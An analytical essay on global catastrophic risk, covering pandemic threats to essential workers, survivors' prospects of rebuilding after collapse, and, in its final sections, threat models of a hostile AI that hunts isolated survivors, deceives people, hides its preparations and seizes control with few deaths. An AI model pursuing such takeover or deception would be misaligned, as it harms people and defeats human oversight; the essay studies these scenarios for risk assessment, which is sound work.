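Few people would accept a 3% risk of death for an ordinary wage, especially if they might also infect their children. In a study published in 2010, Robyn Gershon and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 American essential workers, including police officers, firefighters and hospital staff. Only about half said they would be both able and willing to report for duty in a serious pandemic. People may behave better than they predict, and most essential workers did turn up in 2020, but COVID-19 was much less dangerous to them than a disease that kills a tenth of those it infects would be.

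Workers staying home could do more damage than workers dying. Suppose a power grid's control room has ten qualified operators and needs six to cover its shifts. If 60% of people catch a disease that kills a tenth of those infected, 6% of operators die, and fewer than one control room in 5,000 drops below six. If the disease kills half of those infected, 30% of operators die, and about 15% of control rooms drop below six. If nobody dies but each operator has a 50% chance of staying home, about 62% do. These figures assume that each operator's death or absence is independent of the others'. In practice, colleagues infect one another, so some control rooms would lose nearly everyone and others would lose nobody.

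COVID-19 threatened the supply of essential workers on a small scale. In the spring of 2020, outbreaks closed so many American slaughterhouses that pork processing fell by about 40%, though it was nearly back to normal by June. New York's grid operator had 37 control-room staff live at their workplaces to protect them from infection. In a 2015 simulation of the American food system, Andrew Huff and colleagues found that losing more than a quarter of the workforce could cause widespread food shortages. If a disease killed even a tenth of those infected, many more than a quarter of workers could stay home.

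Once services fail, hospitals lose power, oxygen and staff, which raises the infection fatality rate, and people who never caught the disease die from hunger or dirty water. These failures also worsen each other, since water treatment needs electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel deliveries need drivers. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such failures, and that a total collapse of society in a massive pandemic could make the outcome vastly worse than they estimate. After such a collapse, the death toll would depend partly on how well survivors could rebuild.

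Madhav and colleagues add that governments and the public might react much more strongly to a deadlier disease, which would make the outcome better than they estimate. Frightened people would avoid one another sooner, and fewer might be infected. If the disease killed a tenth of those infected, the rest would recover, and many could return to work with some immunity. That would help if the disease came in waves, provided immunity lasted and food and power remained available through the first wave.

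Much therefore depends on whether a fairly small number of workers can work without being infected. In a 2023 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Anjali Gopal and colleagues proposed giving the workers who maintain food, water, power and public order protective equipment good enough for them to trust with their lives. Reusable respirators would be better than disposable masks because each one can last for months, so a stockpile would not run out in the first few weeks.

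## Estimating whether survivors of a collapse would recover

If a pandemic or another catastrophe brought down food, water and power across most of the world, humanity's future would depend on the survivors. The case for expecting them to recover, meaning here that they or their descendants regain industrial technology, has five premises:

1. Some people survive the catastrophe.
2. They can feed themselves once stored food runs out.
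3. They keep the knowledge that industry requires, or regain it.
4. They rebuild industry.
5. No later disaster kills them off before they finish.

If the first two premises hold, the species lasts for at least a generation. Recovery requires all five, so even small doubts about each premise can substantially lower the chance of recovery. That chance is 77% if each premise has a 95% chance of holding given the ones above it, and 95% if each has a 99% chance.

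In 2013 Timothy Maher and Seth Baum pointed out that researchers had studied how catastrophes happen and how to prevent them, but had neglected the survivors. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* summarises their approach, which compares the environmental and social stresses survivors would face with their resilience. Survivors die when the stresses exceed their resilience. Maher and Baum wanted researchers to identify these stresses for each kind of catastrophe so that people could plan ahead.

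### Quick extinction and slow extinction

In the formula p = c × g × e, resilience affects e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With the earlier illustrative values, including an e of 0.02, p is one in a thousand. Halving e would lower p to one in two thousand.

That calculation leaves out a slower route. Survivors might get through the first decades, fail to rebuild, and die out thousands of years later. If d is the chance of extinction within a generation, and u is the chance that a population which survives that long never recovers and eventually dies out, then:

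e = d + (1 − d) × u

If d is 0.02 and u is 0.05, then e is 0.069 and p rises to about 3.5 in a thousand. Halving d now lowers p by only 14%, while halving u lowers it by 36%. Someone who is sure that a few people would survive any catastrophe has therefore ruled out only the smaller part of the risk.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar argument in a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He distinguished level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which end in extinction. He guessed that civilisation would be much more likely than not to recover from a level 1 event. But because level 1 events are far more likely than level 2 events, he put the total danger to humanity's future from each level in roughly the same range, leaving AI aside. For example, if level 1 events were 20 times as likely, a 5% chance of never recovering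 from one would make the two dangers equal.

Beckstead's main reason for doubt is ignorance. Scholars disagree about why science and living standards advanced so quickly in recent centuries, and no event during that period has killed more than about 5% of humanity. This ignorance is a good reason not to set u at zero, but it gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 20%.

### From half of humanity dead to nearly everyone

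Luisa Rodriguez produced the most detailed estimates of d, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation. She described three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | People left after the struggle that follows | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10–100 million, if civilisation collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
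| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same or worse | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, leftover supplies would last billions of survivors for several months to a year, and she expected armed groups to fight over them. For the smaller population that remained, supplies might last up to a decade or more. She called this time the grace period, when people who had never farmed could learn how. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and even if only a tenth of them could carry on without outside supplies, more than 50 million would probably survive.

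Commenters on her post disagreed about whether losing half of humanity would cause a collapse. One argued that the survivors would need only half as much food and could work the better half of the farmland and oil wells. Another replied that people would refuse to go to work during a pandemic that deadly. Both could be right if the damage came from people staying away from work rather than from the deaths themselves.

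Nuclear winter makes food the main problem. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern. She expected farming to remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand. *No Place to Hide* also favours large islands, but warns that fuel and medicine could quickly run short on any that don't produce their own. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that adequate diets are technically achievable using foods suited to such conditions, if people expand production rapidly. Without preparation, the collapse of agriculture would bring starvation. The number of people who could feed themselves therefore depends partly on plans made beforehand, as Maher and Baum argued.

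If 800,000 people survived, they might be scattered in groups too small to last. Rodriguez estimates the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, the number needed to maintain enough genetic diversity. If the survivors were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Falling below the minimum would raise the risk of extinction but not make it certain. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

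Rodriguez then calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If each of n groups has the same chance f of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is f^n. For 800,000 survivors:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 99% | 0.03% |
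| 10,000 | 80 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 99% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 80% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 99% | 92% |

She thought 90% was the highest plausible failure rate for groups of 10,000, and 80% for groups of 100,000. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

The very small probabilities in the table assume that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5% chance that one cause, such as a lingering pathogen, wipes out every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Uncertainty about f also raises the risk. Suppose f is probably 90% for groups of 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that survival is much harder than it looks and f is 99.9%. If f is 99.9%, the chance that all 80 groups die out is 92%, so the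 overall risk is about 9%, over 400 times the figure in the table.

Evidence is mixed on whether groups of survivors would succeed or fail independently. When the Kikai volcano erupted in southern Japan about 7,300 years ago, people disappeared from some nearby areas for a long time, while communities elsewhere in Japan fared quite differently, according to *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan*. That supports treating distant groups as partly independent. But nineteenth-century European explorers, though fit and well supplied, starved in parts of the Arctic and Australia where local people lived comfortably. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found that it contained almost all the knowledge those explorers had lacked. But reading about a technique is easier than using it while hungry, and every group of city dwellers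 would have the same difficulty.

Rodriguez says she spent ten hours or less on each question. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that very few people have spent serious time on the subject. Her ranking of the three cases is more reliable than any probability assigned to them.

### The Black Death

The closest historical test is the Black Death, which struck Europe, North Africa and parts of Asia in the mid-fourteenth century. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that it killed about 40% of Europe's population. The share of humanity that died is less certain. Steinhardt's list gives 27%, but *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites Toby Ord's estimate of 5–14%, and a video by A Happier World gives about 10%. On the lower estimates, the plague may not qualify as a global catastrophe.

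Even the European figure relies heavily on written records from a few well-documented regions. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) checks it independently, using pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands. Where many farm workers die, fields go out of use and less cereal pollen settles in the mud. Cereal pollen fell sharply in some regions but held steady or rose in others, including Poland, so the plague killed a large share of people in parts of Europe and very few in the rest.

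The plague left buildings, tools, livestock and land intact. At first, crops went unharvested and English real wages fell by about 20% within two years. But England's rulers imposed limits on wages in 1349, and by 1355 England and France were fighting in earnest again. Survivors also ate better. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* (DeWitte, 2014) compared skeletons from London cemeteries and found that people tended to live longer after the plague than before. Better food probably helped, but the plague had also killed many of the frailest people. Modern epidemics can likewise lower later death rates by killing people who would soon have died anyway, an effect called mortality displacement.

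Population took much longer to recover than government or farming. Plague kept returning, and in many parts of Europe the population went on falling until about 1450. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and 3 million in 1500, and did not pass 5 million again until the seventeenth century. Cities appear to have recovered faster. *Pandemics and cities* finds that on average they regained their earlier populations within two centuries, though much of this recovery came from migration. Roosen and Curtis (2018), in *The ‘light touch’ of the Black Death in the Southern Netherlands*, found that newcomers refilled towns so quickly that historians underestimated how many people the region had lost.

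An industrial society might find such losses harder to absorb. At least three quarters of people in every region of medieval Europe lived in the countryside. When half the farmers in a village died, the others had twice as much land each and could grow more food per person, with little help from elsewhere. A modern chip factory that lost half its engineers and half its suppliers might produce nothing. Even in medieval Europe, the loss of trade and markets did damage, and income per head fell in thinly populated Spain. Beckstead adds that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so there was much less progress to disrupt.

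The Black Death is therefore good evidence that farming communities can survive the loss of 40% of their people and repeated epidemics. This supports the premises about surviving, finding food and withstanding later disasters, but not the premise about rebuilding industry, because Europe had no modern industry at the time.

### How long rebuilding might take

Rodriguez's second study examines whether a collapse could leave humanity stuck without industry. She labelled it outdated when she published it, because it was a rough draft from 2019–20 and she had since come to think stagnation somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason for the change was that extreme global warming might make farming much harder for a very long time. The draft is still useful because it gives numbers for steps that others discuss only in words.

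Rodriguez's estimate starts from the pessimistic assumption that survivors lose both industry and farming. People invented farming independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expected it to return within years if the climate allowed. The industrial revolution happened only once, and her best guess was that industry would again take about 10,000 years to follow farming. If Britain was so lucky that it would have industrialised that early in only one of ten reruns of history, the expected wait is about 90,000 years.

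Historians disagree about how much Britain's industrialisation depended on luck. David Christian told Beckstead that something like industrialisation was bound to happen once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr credited an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and thought that without it nobody would ever have developed antibiotics or digital computers.

Survivors would also have ruins to salvage and books to read. Rodriguez estimated how much each difference would speed up rebuilding, with values below 1 meaning a delay:

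| Difference from the first time | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7–90 times |

Dividing the two waiting times by the combined range of speedups gives 100–3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000–33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, and she calls that estimate very speculative. Without institutions and values, the combined range is 0.5–9 times, so rebuilding could take almost twice as long as it did the first time.

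Rodriguez used the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year for natural extinction to estimate the chance that humanity would last long enough to recover. At that rate, the risk of extinction over 33,000 years is about 4%, and she put the overall odds of recovery at 97% or more. A much looser bound, 1 in 14,000 a year, is based only on how long *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the true rate were that high, the risk over 33,000 years would be about 90%.

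Baum's objection that early humans had no fragile modern systems, such as power grids, applies here. One reply is that survivors of a collapse would no longer depend on those systems either, which makes early humans a better model for them than for us. But early humans knew how to live off their surroundings, and they lived in a world without nuclear power reactors, which now number about 440. Baum's objection is stronger against using deep history to estimate d, which covers the fall from modern life to subsistence, than to estimate u, which covers the long period afterwards.

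The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similarly hopeful conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thought that if a catastrophe killed 99% of people, the remaining 80 million or so would probably rebuild. One of his examples is Hiroshima, which regained its population in little more than a decade after the atomic bomb. However, survivors of a worldwide collapse would not have the outside help that Hiroshima had from the rest of Japan.

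### Coal and lost skills

MacAskill put the chance of recovery at roughly 95% if survivors had coal and 90% if they didn't. Industry first grew on fuel that people could dig up with simple tools, and much of it is gone. Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal remains near the surface. In 2018 one open-pit mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors with picks would extract far less than the mine's enormous machines do, but they wouldn't need deep shafts to reach the coal.

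Survivors could replace some coal with charcoal. An acre of managed woodland grows enough wood each year to provide about as much heat as a ton of coal, so Britain would have needed around 50 million acres to replace its coal in 1850. That is nearly nine tenths of the island, even before counting the heat lost in making charcoal. But 80 million survivors would have the world's 10 billion acres of forest to themselves. Fuel would probably be adequate for early workshops and become a serious constraint only as industry and population grew. The longer people keep mining the easiest coal before a collapse, the sooner that constraint would appear.

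Lost skills are harder to replace than fuel. In a small community, most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher and few surpass them, so difficult crafts can decline over generations. Anthropologists call this the Tasmanian effect. The Torres Islanders of the South Pacific forgot how to build seagoing canoes. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing as an example.

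Survivors of a collapse today would have an abundance of printed instructions. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counted about 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. The books would help most with simple, powerful ideas such as germ theory and crop rotation. Surgery and precision engineering also require practice under someone who already has the skill. One machinist built a complete metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, but he didn't have to grow his own food at the same time. Medicine and farming would probably recover much faster than advanced manufacturing.

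### Recovering into the same danger

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse, so survivors who recover in this sense would face that risk again.

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats history as a series of moves between states, such as preindustrial, industrial and a "time of perils" when people can destroy their own civilisation. Each move has a probability, and the sequence ends either in extinction or in the settlement of other star systems, which the author counts as lasting safety. The post doesn't assign values to the probabilities, but made-up values show why they matter.

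Suppose each civilisation has a 40% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of collapsing and starting again. If those odds never change, the chance of eventually reaching safety is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. It is still 80% after a collapse, so collapsing does no lasting harm. Now suppose that each collapse halves the chance of reaching safety, because earlier civilisations have used up the best resources, and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The chance of eventual safety is then 53% before any collapse and 27% after the first.

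The author suspects that phosphorus reserves, which farmers need for fertiliser, would run out around the second or third restart. But scrap metal would be easier to find than ore, forests would regrow during a long gap, and people who remembered the last collapse might be more careful with dangerous technology. Rodriguez thought there were enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but was much less sure about rebuilding many times. Depletion is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that humanity could keep recovering than to doubt that it could recover from one collapse.

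A society that rebuilds its industry could still be worse than the one that collapsed. Beckstead worries that a catastrophe might hit open societies hardest and leave an authoritarian regime dominant, or revive war between states just as people regained powerful weapons. If such a regime became permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe even if industry had fully recovered. He also considers whether a catastrophe could serve as a warning and make people more careful, but he expects the lesson to be too narrow. The 1918 influenza, for example, helps people argue for biosecurity but did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He admits that he can't fully justify his judgement that the harms outweigh the benefits.

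The Black Death made labour scarce, which weakened serfdom in western Europe but not in the east. During the plague, Christians blamed Jews for spreading it. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities, and attackers killed or drove out about half of those communities. Jedwab and colleagues report that in the Holy Roman Empire the violence was worse where no single ruler was firmly in control. That is a bad sign for a world of small, competing groups of survivors, but the different outcomes for serfdom suggest that nobody could predict which values would prevail in the end.

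### What COVID-19 adds to each premise

The world has largely recovered from COVID-19, but this is weak evidence about whether survivors of a collapse would recover, because optimists and pessimists on that question would both have expected it. Suppose optimists would have given a 99.9% chance of recovering from the loss of 0.28% of humanity, and pessimists 99%. Someone who was 50% confident in the optimists' view should then become 50.2% confident. Particular events during the pandemic provide slightly more evidence.

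| Premise | Evidence from COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Some people survive | A little in favour: Tokelau, a group of Pacific atolls, recorded no cases until December 2022, though ships kept supplying it |
| They feed themselves | None: farms, fuel and trade kept going |
| They keep or regain knowledge | None about losing experts or libraries, but a little against easy teaching, since pupils fell behind when schools closed |
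| They rebuild industry | None about rebuilding from ruins, but a little against quick repair, because of the chip shortage |
| No later disaster kills them first | A little against: about 25 million children missed routine vaccine doses in 2021 |

The chip shortage began when carmakers cancelled orders in early 2020 and chip factories sold that capacity to electronics firms. Carmakers built over nine million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage, although no factory had lost much of its workforce to the virus. If a change in orders could disrupt an intact industry for more than a year, survivors who had to replace factories, suppliers and engineers would face a far longer delay.

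COVID-19 also offers evidence about whether the fates of different groups of survivors would be independent. Its rapid spread suggests that a deadlier virus could strike most of the world's communities before they had time to separate. This is evidence against independence during the initial catastrophe, but not afterwards, when aircraft would no longer be carrying infected people between continents.

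## Testing whether resilience to a virus carries over to a hostile AI

Once aircraft stop flying, distance protects scattered survivors from a virus, which can't search for them as an intelligent attacker could. Some AI researchers fear that a future AI system will pursue goals that conflict with human survival and be capable enough to achieve them. COVID-19 is reassuring about such a system only to the extent that the things that made the pandemic survivable would still apply.

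| What helped people survive COVID-19 | Whether it would help against a hostile AI |
|---|---|
| The virus had no goals, and gained nothing by killing people | No, if the AI could achieve more with people dead or powerless |
| It could not anticipate countermeasures | No; an AI could plan around a defence before anyone used it |
| It missed some remote people by chance | Only while the AI was unable or unwilling to look for them |
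| It left human institutions in charge | Not if the AI controlled them or deceived the people who ran them |
| Most infected people recovered with some immunity | No clear counterpart |
| It needed living people in order to spread | Partly; an AI needs electricity, computers and, for now, people to maintain them |

The virus could not plan ahead. The Omicron variant evaded much of the protection that vaccines gave against infection, but it arose through chance mutations and natural selection, almost a year after vaccination began. A hostile AI that could read about a vaccine in development might have prepared for it before anyone received a dose.

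Recovery depends most on people controlling their institutions. People regained their old life expectancy and income through hospitals, companies and central banks that they had run throughout the pandemic. A hostile AI would still need electricity and maintenance, which gives people some protection, and much of the case for optimism depends on that need.

### Agency risk

To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe has to reach everyone. A burst of gamma rays from space might do so by striking the whole planet, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a ubiquity risk. They class a deadly pandemic as a vector risk, because people carry it. In an agency risk, an intelligent actor, which could be a machine, tries to reach every person.

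A hostile AI can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. A shelter stocked for a pandemic works as long as nobody brings the infection inside. An AI that knew where the shelter was could attack it or wait for the supplies to run out. Submarines might do better, because navies built them to hide from intelligent enemies, but their crews need more food after a few months.

A hostile AI would also test the other layers of defence differently. An epidemic gives people repeated chances to intervene, but an AI catastrophe might not. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They class this as a leverage risk, in which the damage grows enormously in very few steps, though they say it could also be a rapid cascade. COVID-19 provides evidence about g, the chance that a catastrophe becomes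 global, only for threats that grow the way epidemics do.

In a 2020 classification scheme, the origin of an AI catastrophe was "unseen", meaning that the people who triggered it would not know the danger. That label is out of date, because hundreds of AI researchers have since signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Under the same scheme, an AI catastrophe would now be a foreseen accident, so people can at least design safeguards in advance.

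An intelligent attacker could raise e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. This illustration assumes that a virus and an AI have the same c (0.5) and g (0.1) as before, and that either catastrophe leaves 50 isolated groups of survivors whose fates are independent. If each group has a 92.5% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.925^50, or about 2%, the value of e used earlier. An AI that searched for survivors would make each group more likely to die out.

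| Each group's chance of dying out | e | p = 0.5 × 0.1 × e |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% (a virus reaches groups by chance) | 0.02 | 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 97% (an AI searches for them, with limited success) | 0.22 | 0.011, or 1 in 90 |
| 99% (an AI finds nearly all of them) | 0.61 | 0.030, or 1 in 33 |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A fairly small rise in the danger to each group multiplies the danger to the species, because extinction requires every group to fail. More shelters would also help much less against the AI. Doubling the number of groups to 100 cuts e from 2% to 0.04% in the virus case, but only from 61% to 37% when the AI finds nearly everyone. If the AI had one method that worked against every group, extra shelters might not help at all.

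Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending on a layer of defence that is almost certain to fail. For example, a large asteroid impact would become a global catastrophe almost immediately, so they recommend spending on prevention and resilience rather than response. By the same reasoning, if a hostile AI could find nearly all survivors, money would be better spent on preventing the catastrophe or stopping it early.

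### RAND's case that people are hard to wipe out

The most detailed argument for optimism is in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as success.

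The team examined three threats that an AI might exploit. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion on each.

| Scenario | Why some people might survive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Using all 12,000 or so warheads would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and would leave some farmland usable | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction |
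| Engineered pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves | Could not say whether extinction is likely, and could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | If ordinary climate change merely sped up, people could move towards the poles | A true extinction threat if someone mass-produced much more potent greenhouse gases |

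The hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear war but not for all three scenarios. The RAND team called the heating scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure how an AI would help bring it about. They also thought a capable attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everybody. And they thought the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

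The team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that cause the damage, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human maintainers. The team thought none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

The hardest condition for a hostile AI to meet may be keeping itself running. Data centres depend on power stations, power stations on fuel and spare parts, and chip factories on thousands of suppliers. A pandemic that emptied control rooms would shut down computers as well as water pumps. An AI that attacked too early would destroy what it runs on, probably before it had reached the last isolated communities. Until robots could do all the work of maintaining these systems, even a hostile AI would have a reason to keep many people alive. Preparing in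 secret would also be difficult, because large industrial projects take years and employ people who might notice something wrong. Other AI systems might also help defenders.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions as if they were independent can make extinction look less likely than it is. If each had a 30% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. But an AI that could deceive people for years would probably also be good at gaining control of machines. If meeting one condition guaranteed the rest, the chance would be 30%. Vermeer calls the idea of extinction by AI "not absurd" and thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

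The requirement for an explicit aim is also doubtful. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by hunting them or clearing their land. An AI that took over land and energy for some other purpose might do the same to people. RAND could reply that eight billion adaptable people would resist far more effectively than any animal, but that would hold only while people controlled enough land, energy and weapons to resist.

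Vermeer opposes halting AI development to avoid what he calls a highly uncertain catastrophe, because people value the benefits AI is likely to bring. He recommends researching AI safety, reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Most of these measures would be useful even if no AI ever became hostile.

### Losing control with few deaths

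Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population to control it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, makes this its main objection to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. Adding the roughly 2,300 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting brings the share to 0.04%, a seventh of the share of humanity that COVID-19 killed.

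The Observatory also asks why an AI should limit itself to the three methods its critics thought of. It suggests that an AI might shape people's beliefs through the media, or hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace, if it wanted to.

A commenter on the post objected that a critic should describe at least one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. He also argued that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The reply was that control makes killing easier, as past genocides show, and that an AI with lasting control would not need to hurry.

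Both sides have a point because they address different questions. RAND's arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist and hide. It is little help in judging whether an AI could take control, after which people might keep the power stations running under its orders. The Observatory admits that its account is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. The Dutch comparison shows that control can change hands with few deaths, but the German army was already strong enough to invade, and nobody has shown how an AI would become that strong.

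Whether permanent loss of control to AI is an existential catastrophe depends on what life under it would be like. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable private freedom, from loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. The paper counts loss of autonomy as existential, along with extinction and a drastic long-term fall in population, but not loss of political control alone. Under the definition used here, a permanently harsh or stagnant regime would qualify as an existential catastrophe, and a generous one might not.

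We can't recognize such a catastrophe by its death toll. If an AI takeover of the world had the same ratio of deaths to population as Rotterdam, about a million people would die, too few for a global catastrophe even by Bostrom and Cirkovic's loose definition. The formula p = c × g × e would also miss it, because it measures only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that humanity could lose its potential in other ways, but they leave those out of their scheme.

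Recovery also requires the threat to end, or at least to weaken. Life expectancy rose again only once COVID-19 was killing far fewer people, and recurring plague delayed Europe's recovery from the Black Death. The Netherlands regained its independence in 1945 because other countries' armies defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside armies to defeat it. People could regain power only if the AI broke down, made a serious mistake or gave up control, and an AI that could anticipate resistance would try to guard against breakdowns and mistakes.

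### Misuse of AI and AI acting on its own goals

The evidence from COVID-19 is much more relevant to people using AI to cause a pandemic than to a hostile AI. AI could make attacks more frequent and the pathogens worse, but a spreading pathogen could not read public health plans or look for islands that had closed their borders. Early detection, respirators, vaccines and protecting essential workers would still help. The attackers could release something else, but a small group of people would have limited means of finding every survivor.

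| Stage | People misuse AI to cause a pandemic | An AI acts on its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Depends on limiting access to dangerous AI capabilities and materials | Depends on the AI's goals and on people's ability to control it |
| Response | COVID-19 is useful evidence, with allowance for a deadlier pathogen | COVID-19 is useful only if the attack includes a pathogen |
| Resilience | Isolation may protect some people | The AI may look for isolated people |
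| Recovery | Can begin once the epidemic fades | May never begin if the AI stays in control |

If an AI with its own goals also began with a pandemic, the same medical defences would help at first. According to RAND's analysis of pathogens, that help would end once people isolated themselves and the AI needed some other way to reach them.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, tries to quantify this distinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The figures below assume that someone develops AGI by 2070.

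| Type of AI catastrophe | Unrecoverable | Recoverable | Unrecoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 63% |
| Other, such as pandemics or nuclear war made worse by AI | 6.0% | 10.9% | 36% |

The entry gives catastrophes without loss of control a better chance of recovery because people in charge of an AI would probably have some way to limit the damage. This is plausible, but the shares are the authors' judgements, entered as single numbers with no range of uncertainty. The authors adapted the total of 26% from predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus about events that reduce the world's population by at least a tenth. A takeover with few deaths would not count, so the estimate for loss of control leaves out the case that most worries the Existential Risk Observatory.

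### Which past events to compare AI with

COVID-19 is only one possible starting point for estimating the danger from AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compares six reference classes for AI that surpasses human abilities. He estimates the chance of extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. The table gives his ranges for the first 50 years, with weighted averages in brackets.

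| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources | His reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 0–67% (6.7%) | Near 0–50% (6.0%) | Animals may die out from different causes; AI may differ in kind from any species |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0–0.056% (0.005%) | – | AI is an agent, so it may do more damage; it is also more speculative; survivors may see an unusually safe record |
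| Governments and corporations | – | 4.7–50% (20%) | It is unclear what belongs to an organisation and what to its members; organisations may be less intelligent than AI, or more |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–18% (14%) | Deciding which inventions seemed threatening is subjective; the extinction estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.10% (0.07%) | 34–69% | Extrapolating from present systems is hard to defend; the economic figures are probably unrealistic |
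| Defective products | Near 0–59% (2.3%) | – | Defining a catastrophe takes judgement; a faulty car is unlike an AI with the wrong goals |

For earlier inventions, the column on control instead shows the chance that a major invention transforms society. Some of the summaries are also unreliable. The table omits the average share of the economy for AI systems to date because that average, 30.5%, is below the bottom of its own range. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough.

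He combines the classes in different ways and gets estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of resources under AI control. He expects the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of power, to fall between the two ranges. His averages for control, about 16–26%, are far above his averages for extinction, about 0.03–4%. If that is right, evidence that humanity is hard to kill off is relevant to only part of the danger.

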